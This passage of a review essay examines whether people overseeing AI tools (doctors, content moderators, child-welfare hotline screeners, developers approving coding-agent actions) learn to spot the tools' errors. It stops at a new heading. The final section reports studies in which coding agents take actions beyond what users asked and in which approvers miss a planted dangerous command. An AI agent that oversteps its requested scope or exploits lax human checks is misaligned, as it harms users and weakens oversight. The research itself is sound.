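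A longer study in Japan found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI was introduced maintained a high detection rate without it, and those who had found fewer showed no significant change.

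But detecting more adenomas is useful only if doctors still find the dangerous growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group say that the cancers were so large that AI would not have made much difference to finding them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in other ways. They also say that studies of skill loss have differed too much for definite conclusions. Sánchez likewise concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

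Detection rates with the AI switched off also don't measure how well doctors find the growths that the AI fails to mark when it is on. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers missed many more unmarked cancers as soon as they began using the tool, long before their skills could have faded.

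## Content moderators working with automated classifiers

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional social media moderators, who spent about 18 seconds on each post. At that pace, a moderator would judge almost 1,400 posts in a seven-hour shift, whereas the average radiologist in the five-year study saw about 13 of the AI's flags a year. Seeing so much of a model's output may still not teach moderators its faults, because they see only some of its errors and rarely find out whether their own decisions were right.

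### What each step can teach

Moderation starts with a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories such as hate speech. According to Calabrese and colleagues, platforms immediately remove posts that the classifier flags with high confidence. Human moderators judge the other suspected violations, including posts that users have reported. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok's EU transparency report for the first half of 2026 lists about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them without human review.

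Moderators therefore mainly see the posts the model is least certain about. They may learn that its low-confidence flags are often wrong, but they can't learn much about its confident mistakes, because the system removes those posts before a person looks at them.

The moderator then confirms or reverses the flag. This gives the moderator practice in applying the platform's policy, but it doesn't show whether the moderator or the model was right when they disagree. Posts have no equivalent of the later scan that can sometimes reveal a missed blood clot. Calabrese and colleagues note that platforms generally treat professional moderators' decisions as the correct answers.

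A moderator and a model may sometimes disagree only because they have different thresholds for calling a comment toxic. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes a study in which a platform's AI, its professional moderators and its users judged the same comments and applied different thresholds. A moderator who comes to agree with the model more often may just have moved towards its threshold.

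Platforms also audit a sample of moderators' decisions, usually by having a second person check them against the policy. An audit can correct a moderator's misunderstanding of a rule, but the moderator learns about the model from it only if the auditor also explains what the model got wrong and whether it often makes that mistake. A moderator who knows the policy well could get a good audit score without knowing anything about the model. So could one who confirms nearly every flag, if most flags are right.

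Appeals uncover many wrong decisions. Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms overturned 30% of them, according to Agence Europe. That figure is not the error rate of the model or the moderators, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. Moderators could still learn a lot about wrong removals if platforms told them the results of appeals against removals they had confirmed. They would learn much less about harmful posts that the model left up, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal. A moderator may see such a post only if another user reports it.

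### Choosing in advance where to trust a model

People can also study a model before it goes into use and decide which of its flags to trust. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 crowdworkers did this by writing keyword rules. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of the person's keywords and the model judged it toxic. A comparison group wrote the kind of rules Reddit moderators already use, which report every comment containing a listed word, regardless of a model's judgment.

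Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the researchers had trained the model on. The others worked with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. Everyone outside the comparison group also saw the model's classifications, but nobody told them which were right. Participants earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

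In about ten minutes, people wrote rules that made the model more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit, meaning that a larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic. On Wikipedia, the model combined with these rules also beat the comparison group's rules. On Reddit it didn't, because the model was so weak there that about two in five of its flags were wrong even with a very strict cut-off.

People can evidently find some of a model's strengths quickly if they look for them. But part of the gain may have come from their knowledge of language. Someone who has never seen the model can list slurs that are nearly always abusive, and the model will mostly be right when it flags comments containing them. Running the comparison group's keywords through the model as well would show how much people gained by watching it.

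Information about the model also misled some people. One group saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. On Reddit, this group's rules were less precise as a set than the comparison group's. Lai and colleagues suspect that people copied words from the list without checking how the model handled them. One listed word, a common swear word, is a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit, where people also swear in friendly comments. About 59% of the group chose it, but it was not among the comparison group's ten most popular choices. However, people who saw only the model's verdicts chose it just as often, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

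The model was far worse on Reddit comments, but participants working with them were not significantly less confident in the model or in their rules.

Lai and colleagues also mention an informal trial of a version of the model that reported comments to the moderators of a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised many false alarms. Like the radiologists, the moderators had learned about the false alarms but had no similar way to notice the comments it missed.

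### Professional moderators and wrong flags

Calabrese and colleagues studied 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires. Each judged 2,400 posts, all described on screen as reported for possible harm. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as a target or a dehumanising comparison. The researchers simulated a model's mistakes by including posts that broke no rule (10%) and posts that broke a rule but had a wrong explanation (another 10%).

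Highlighting saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, while the general rule saved none. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on posts that broke no rule or had a wrong explanation. The separate results for those posts matter because 90% of all the posts were violations, so a moderator who confirmed every flag would have scored 90% overall. Without explanations, the moderators' scores ranged from 73% to 92%.

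Wrong explanations did not noticeably push these professionals into accepting wrong flags, which is more reassuring than the experiments in which wrong advice misled doctors. But every post carried a notice that it had been reported, so the experiment can't show how much the flag itself swayed them. The moderators' answers were also scored against crowdworkers' labels, which the researchers had partly revised, so some apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

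Some moderators noticed that explanations were wrong and criticised them afterwards, but the experiment did not test whether they could predict where the next mistake would come. Each moderator judged about 240 posts that broke no rule, enough to compare early decisions with late ones, but when the researchers analysed order, they looked at speed. All the moderators who were slower with highlighting had seen it first. They were probably slower because they were still getting used to the posts, which many found different from those they normally review. Since nobody told the moderators which flags were wrong, there is little reason to expect they became better at spotting wrong flags.

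### How long moderators have worked with a model

No study appears to have measured whether moderators get better with use at telling a model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Researchers have mostly measured how people perform in a single session, often with lay people instead of moderators. *ComplLLM* (2026), for example, had each participant judge the toxicity of 28 conversations with different kinds of AI help. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested 450 people on reporting illegal content. When the AI made errors, people chose the right legal category more often if it gave arguments for and against several categories than if it suggested only one. Such studies can help platforms design better interfaces, but a single session is too short to measure what moderators learn over a year.

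Liu and Wei (2026) followed the same 31 people before, during and after they used a language model to help them judge credibility. The participants became more sceptical and stayed so after the help ended, and their reasoning improved. But they were ordinary users rather than moderators, and their greater scepticism may only mean that they accepted less, not that they were better at telling what was credible.

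Moderators' effort could also change as they use a classifier. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, but tried less hard when the AI was confident. Moderators who behaved this way would reject some good advice and miss many of the model's confident errors.

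Moderators' long experience with a model may also become outdated, because platforms are replacing the models. Lai and colleagues used a classifier trained on labelled comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a shift from such classifiers to language models that read a written policy and have to resolve whatever it leaves unclear. A platform can then change the model's behaviour just by rewording the policy.

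*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays Meta's claim that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, as well as employees' accounts that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Both could be true, since the systems could make fewer mistakes on average and still do badly in some languages. Meta's figure compares AI with human reviewers, so it doesn't show how well people catch the AI's errors.

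### What platforms have to report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, they must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

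Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to follow it, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives some of the platforms' figures for their automated tools. Recall is the share of violations that the tool catches. The last column is calculated from the other three:

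$$\text{share violating} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{(1 - \text{recall}) + \text{recall} \times \dfrac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested posts that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
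| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

By Facebook's figures, for every 100 violations the tool catches 52, misses 48 and wrongly flags about two harmless posts. Misses outnumber wrong flags by about 22 to 1, but a moderator who reviews only flagged posts will see none of the misses. Facebook can still report an accuracy that rounds to 100% because violations are so rare. YouTube's accuracy is no better than that of a tool that flags nothing. Its reported recall is so low that it may be an artefact of YouTube submitting ranges instead of the averages the template asks for.

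The platforms don't seem to have tested their tools on comparable posts. If each platform's three figures describe the same posts, nearly everything in TikTok's sample broke a rule, while almost nothing in Facebook's did. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts, since a tool with that precision and recall would be right almost 90% of the time or more. Comparing one period with another is also risky. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of that year, and the drop to 91.8% under the new template probably reflects a different measure.

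Even perfectly consistent figures of this kind would not show whether moderators had learned a model's faults, because they describe the tool. Calculating d′ requires both the share of wrong flags that moderators reverse and the share of right flags that they reverse by mistake, and the figures include neither. Snap publishes its data on automated tools and on moderators in separate files (Snap, *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport*, 2026). Article 42 covers moderators' training and qualifications, but not how long they have worked with the current model or whether they can find its errors.

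A tool's reported error rate can also fall because people check its output less carefully, like the apparent miss rate in the mammogram example. Suppose 10% of a model's flags are wrong and the platform counts only the wrong flags that moderators reverse. If moderators go from reversing 80% of the wrong flags to 40%, the reported error rate falls from 8% to 4%.

Staff changes make trends even harder to interpret, as they did for the radiologists. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than in October 2024, according to Drecksler.

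The EU's public database, in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions, does not solve these problems, because researchers studying moderators' judgement cannot reliably tell which decisions a moderator made. Trujillo and colleagues found that X had marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although they often came almost instantly after the post. Facebook and Instagram had marked none as fully automated, despite describing extensive automation in their reports.

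## Child welfare workers using a risk score

Doctors in the experiments above often followed an AI's wrong advice. Call screeners at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Their tool displayed wrong scores on real cases for more than a year, and they resisted many of these scores without knowing that the tool was faulty.

When someone calls about a child, often a teacher or relative, a screener looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, uses such records to produce a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk). Its first version predicted how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate, and how likely the county was to remove the child from home within two years if it did. The screener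 saw only the highest score for any child in the report. A removal score of 18 or more brought up a "mandatory" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

### The fault and the comparison it allowed

The fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, including parts of families' child welfare history. Researchers later had both the score each screener saw and a score recalculated from the correct data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) grouped calls by the displayed score and, within each group, compared calls whose score was too low with the rest. If screeners had followed the score blindly, both kinds of call would have led to investigations equally often.

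When the displayed score was 11 to 15, almost 60% of calls that should have scored higher led to an investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Calls that warranted a mandatory flag led to investigations at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations mostly supported these decisions. In the same 11-to-15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the other investigated families. The caseworkers who visit families don't see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But caseworkers did not visit the families whom screeners turned away, so nobody knows how many at-risk children the screeners missed.

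There is much less evidence that screeners resisted scores that were too high. Overall, 66% of calls with a mandatory flag led to an investigation, compared with 57% of calls flagged by mistake. But Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper with the same main title, counted only 41 mistaken flags, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They even found hints of automation bias. Mistaken flags seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, but neither result met their strict test of significance.

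The errors were also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the features of a case. Because the fault replaced recorded history with zeros, it probably affected families with long records more. Calls whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of an investigation than other calls with the same corrected score. The families in those calls were also more likely to need services, so the calls may have been more serious in ways that the corrected score did not capture.

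### Resisting an error without noticing it

Screeners could have produced this pattern without recognising that any score was wrong. Suppose that a screener combines the score with her own reading of the case:

$$\text{judged risk} = w \times \text{displayed score} + (1-w) \times \text{own reading}$$

Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12, but the first should have scored 18. If the screener reads both sets of records correctly and gives the score half the weight (*w* = 0.5), she will judge the families' risk to be 15 and 12. She will be more likely to investigate the first family, even though she doesn't suspect the tool of a mistake. If she ignored the score, she would separate the families even better, judging their risk to be 18 and 12.

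A screener with model-specific expertise would also give the score less weight in the kinds of cases the tool tends to get wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues' comparison does not measure this. It shows that screeners did not follow the score blindly, so *w* was below 1. They did take the score into account, since the investigation rate for calls that deserved a mandatory flag rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed around 45%.

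De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners could compensate for the fault because they had heard the call and could still see the correct records. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested whether this earlier experience mattered by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked extensively both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 who had started later and 49 temporary workers. The newer workers followed the score more closely, but the study found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault.

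The study had so few screeners that it could have missed a real difference. It also compared them by their experience before the tool was introduced, so it doesn't show whether anyone improved by using it. A more direct test would compare how each screener responded to wrong scores early and late in the period when the tool was faulty, but nobody appears to have published one.

Cheng and Chouldechova report that screeners were unaware of the fault and that it lasted until February 2019. According to another study, discussed below, the wrong scores ended in December 2017. Either way, screeners used the tool for well over a year without identifying the systematic error, even though they were often right to disagree with individual scores.

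### What workers worked out about the tool

By 2021, workers had nevertheless formed detailed beliefs about how the tool behaved. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The county had published the model's documentation but told its workers little about the model, because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff had attended a three-hour introduction before the launch, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, but those interviewed mostly remembered learning how to run the tool.

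Screeners learned the rest of what they knew about the tool by using it. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and discussed surprising scores with colleagues in their shared office. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular family member, to see how much that person changed the score. Kawakami and colleagues compared the screeners' resulting beliefs about the tool with its documentation.

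| What workers believed | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims raise it | Largely correct |
| More people in the report raise it | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but more children lower it |
| More contact with public services and the justice system raises it | Partly correct: substance abuse and juvenile probation raise it, but neurotic disorders lower it slightly and welfare records no longer count |
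| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong: it has counted since 2018 |

Workers' other beliefs about the tool were guesses. They thought that poor families and those from disadvantaged racial groups tended to score higher, but could not tell whether the tool used race and income directly or used related factors. They didn't know how much each factor counted, and one wondered whether dead relatives could affect a score. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when she ran the tool again with no apparent change to the inputs.

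Two of the mistaken beliefs would have been correct in 2017. The county added allegation types to the model in 2018 and removed welfare records that November. Workers may have learned how the old version behaved and not noticed the changes, or newer staff may have picked up outdated beliefs from colleagues. Either would be an example of an update making an overseer's knowledge obsolete.

The betting game gave screeners immediate feedback, but only on how well they predicted the score. A screener could become very good at predicting the score without learning when it was wrong. To learn that, screeners would need feedback on what happened to the children, and it can take up to two years to find out whether a prediction was right. Even then, the outcome is hard to interpret, because the county's decision to investigate can make a child's removal from home more likely.

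It is also not always clear what counts as an error. Workers mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted events over two years. A worker and the tool could both be right about a truant teenager who is in no immediate danger but may end up in care. Overriding the score in such a case doesn't show that the worker has found a fault in the tool.

### Knowing the tool and knowing the case

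In one case, the tool gave a low score, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit. Workers decided to investigate. A screener using the tool for the first time could have made the same decision, because it required domain expertise and the facts from the call but no knowledge of how the tool usually scores cases.

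Custody disputes are different, because workers had noticed that parents who repeatedly report each other can drive up a family's score. A screener who knows this has a reason to discount a high score if she learns from the call that the parents are fighting over custody. This could be real expertise about the model. But the workers' beliefs, like those of the radiologists who described their tool's recurring errors, were not tested against outcomes, so it is unclear whether discounting these scores improved their decisions.

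Kawakami and colleagues found that workers relied heavily on details of the call and the family's circumstances. This supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation of why screeners resisted errors in 2016 and 2017, although the interviews took place years later and concerned a newer version of the tool. Screeners most likely resisted errors mainly because they had information that the score lacked. Their knowledge of the tool may also have helped, but no study has isolated its effect.

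Overseers in other jobs may not have this advantage. A content moderator often sees little more than the post the classifier has processed. If screeners succeeded because of the call and the records, they could depend much more on the score without that information, however long they had used it.

People may also fail to act on extra information when they have it. Staff knew that county analysts monitored how often they overrode mandatory flags, and some said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but the researchers then watched her switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high but below the level that triggers the flag. Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up on their feedback making a difference. They may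 therefore have become more willing to accept its scores for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Racial disparities and a dispute over the data

Workers' disagreements with the tool also affected which families the county investigated. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points.

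The county then objected that the researchers had used the wrong dataset and exclusions, and it supplied new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the study.

| Gap between Black and white children's investigation rates | Original analysis | With the county's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the score | 9 points | 7.1 points |
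| Workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |

The main result held up in the new analysis, but the finding that the score alone was more accurate than workers using it did not. The score was 51.0% accurate and the workers 46.5% in the original analysis, compared with 48.4% and 50.4% in the new one. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data which was better. Accuracy was also hard to measure because an investigation can change what happens to a child.

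The smaller racial gap is weak evidence that workers learned the tool's faults. If they had followed the score alone in half of the cases and tossed a coin in the other half, the gap would have fallen from 17.9 points to about 9. Workers could also have reduced the gap by continuing to judge cases much as they had before the tool, when it was 7.8 points. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on a child's race.

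Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) argue in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool should be compared with human decisions made without it. On that basis, they found that it reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals. Two of the three were on the team that built the tool. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a gap of about 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. The tool could have narrowed disparities compared with earlier human decisions, and workers using it could have narrowed them further compared with the score alone, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict.

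### Later evaluations

The county still describes the tool as a support for screeners' judgement. In the second phase of their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) set out to assess whether the tool led screeners to select more higher-risk children for investigation and whether it reduced later reports and removals. A useful score could improve these outcomes even if screeners never learn where it fails.

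*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a child protection risk score. Giving workers access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, possibly because it prompted workers to compare Black children with other children who had low scores. This suggests that a score can correct workers' errors, too. To find out whether workers become better at correcting the score's errors, an evaluation would need to follow the same workers over time and test them on cases where the score is known to be wrong.

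## Developers approving a coding agent's actions

A call screener in Allegheny County saw one risk score per call, but a developer using a coding agent may have to judge dozens of actions in an afternoon. The developer can also choose to stop judging most of them.

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it reads the code, makes a change, checks the result and repeats these steps until it is done, according to Anthropic's description of its own agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that one request leads to about ten actions on average. The developer has to oversee these actions as well as the finished code, because some can do harm without leaving a trace in the code. For example, a command may delete data or open a file of passwords.

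Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several ways to approve a coding agent's actions. In manual mode, Claude Code stops at a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the developer approves or refuses. Developers can also approve kinds of action in advance or turn off nearly all prompts. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, a second model checks the actions rather than the developer. In every mode, the developer can watch the agent work and interrupt it.

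### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

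Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. If so, they have gained model-specific expertise through routine use.

But a user who has approved everything in advance has no prompts to refuse, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. If *a* is the share of turns that run automatically, then

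$$\text{interruption rate} = a\,r_{\text{auto}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{manual}}$$

where the *r*'s are the interruption rates in the two kinds of session. Suppose that neither rate changes with experience and that *a* rises from 20% to 40%. To produce the whole increase from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of automatic turns and only 1% of manual ones. If they interrupted automatic turns three times as often as manual ones, the overall rate would reach only 6.4%. The change of mode therefore probably explains part of the increase, but not all of it.

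Independent data also suggest that delegating more doesn't necessarily lead to more interruptions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work publicly. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, yet the interruption rate in Claude Code stayed stable. These developers were early adopters, and the comparison tracks change over calendar time rather than as each developer gained experience. They also corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it, so interruptions are a small part of how people steer an agent.

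Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before the analysis came out averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may also have interrupted more from the start. How often users intervene also depends on the agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

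None of these figures shows whether users interrupted the right turns. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. The figures don't separate new users from experienced ones. To find out whether experienced users judge Claude's work better, researchers would need to compare how often each group interrupted turns that were going wrong and turns that were going well. Nobody appears to have done this.

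### Wrong turns and risky actions

If experienced developers monitor selectively, they should look more closely at the actions that matter most. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. The developers were somewhat selective. When an agent asked to read secret or sensitive files, 21% often approved the request without close review, compared with 36% when it asked to use the internet or other outside tools.

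Other answers fit the idea less well. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review the remaining requests less closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that may be due to chance. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and they don't show whether anyone became less careful with experience.

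Developers said they intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Such commands may be rarer, but some errors are also much easier to discover than others, as in radiology and moderation. A developer can see that an agent has built the wrong feature, but may never learn that it read a file of passwords. Routine use could therefore teach developers to notice when an agent is going off course, but not to spot a dangerous command.

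### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command caused no harm.

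Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose computer holds years of work might read commands more carefully. But people often try harder when they know they're being evaluated.

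It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them developers. If they could all recognise the danger by reading the prompt, the result implies that only about one in seven read it properly. If some could not, the study partly measured a lack of domain expertise.

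Anthropic published the result while announcing that it would replace manual approval with its own automated check, so it had a product to justify. The article also omits details an independent researcher would want, including the tasks and the full set of commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but wants independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about resisting attacks.

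Other evidence makes a low catch rate plausible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the actions that exceeded the user's request went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. People do much better when they expect trouble. Players of a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* caught about two thirds of the threats, but the game warned them in advance, and about a third of its commands were threats, far more than a developer would meet at work.

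The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous command. If testers worked for a fixed time, those who read each prompt slowly might never have reached 50 prompts. Suppose half the testers were careful and caught 30% of the dangerous commands, while the other half hurried and caught 5%. Early in a session, they would together catch 17.5%. If only the hurried half got past 50 prompts, the rate after that would be 5%, even though nobody had become less attentive. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the study didn't measure whether any individual got worse.

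Even if attention did fall, the testers may only have become more willing to approve commands. If they refused 5% of routine commands early on and 1% later, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.7 both times, but Anthropic doesn't report those rates.

### Fatigue within a session and learning over months

The February analysis compares people with different amounts of experience, while the August study compares early and late moments within a session. A tired developer should recover by the next morning, but knowledge of the agent should last, and so might a habit of clicking "approve". Experienced users may therefore have learned something despite the August result. The rise in interruptions still doesn't show that they would have caught the dangerous command.

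Fatigue explains little of the testers' overall failure. Those who reached the command early, after relatively few prompts, still missed it about 83% of the time, compared with 86% for all testers.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 32% said they supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, so software should not treat it as evidence of trust.

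Stepping back from a reliable agent may also be sensible, but a developer who no longer reads the prompts can't notice an unusual command.

Researchers could separate the effects of fatigue and experience by giving a dangerous command to both new and experienced users, randomly assigning people in each group to see it near the start of a session or after 50 prompts. If experienced users caught it more often than new users near the start, without refusing more safe commands, they would be better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they caught it less often, they would probably have formed a lasting habit of approving. No published study appears to have done this, though Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that experience with agents did not predict who caught hidden defects in finished code.

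### Why developers reject plans more often than commands

According to Anthropic's August article, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes what to do, and it normally edits nothing until the developer agrees. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

A 97% approval rate isn't a sign of carelessness in itself. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve exactly that many. Plans also contain many decisions, any of which can prompt an objection. If developers objected to each decision 3% of the time, independently of the others, the share of plans they rejected would be

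$$1 - 0.97^{\,n}$$

where *n* is the number of decisions in a plan. With 16 decisions, that comes to 39%. Developers could therefore reject this many plans without judging any single decision more critically than they judge a command.

Rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary part of the work. Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan, "No, keep planning", lets the developer tell the agent what to change. A developer who chooses it may have found a serious mistake or just thought of a better idea.

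Still, plans probably hold developers' attention better than prompts to run commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding* analysis estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Developers can therefore compare a plan with a goal they already have in mind, while a prompt to run a command usually concerns a detail they had left to the agent.

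Plans also contain more information than the usual approval prompt, which is a single line containing a raw command. A command that runs a script, for instance, doesn't show what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval systems and finds that these prompts give users the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give them the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt had contributed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands. These developers may already have been more careful, but inspecting the changes also gives a reviewer something specific to check.

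How often developers are asked for approval probably matters too. They review a plan before the work starts, but permission prompts keep interrupting the work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using a faster tool.

To test whether plans keep developers' judgement active, researchers could plant the same dangerous step in a plan for some developers and in a permission prompt for others. They would also have to count how many harmless plans and prompts each group rejected. Even if developers judged plans much better than prompts, they would still need some check on the work that follows, because an agent can run a command that wasn't in its plan.

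## Reviewing code written by a model

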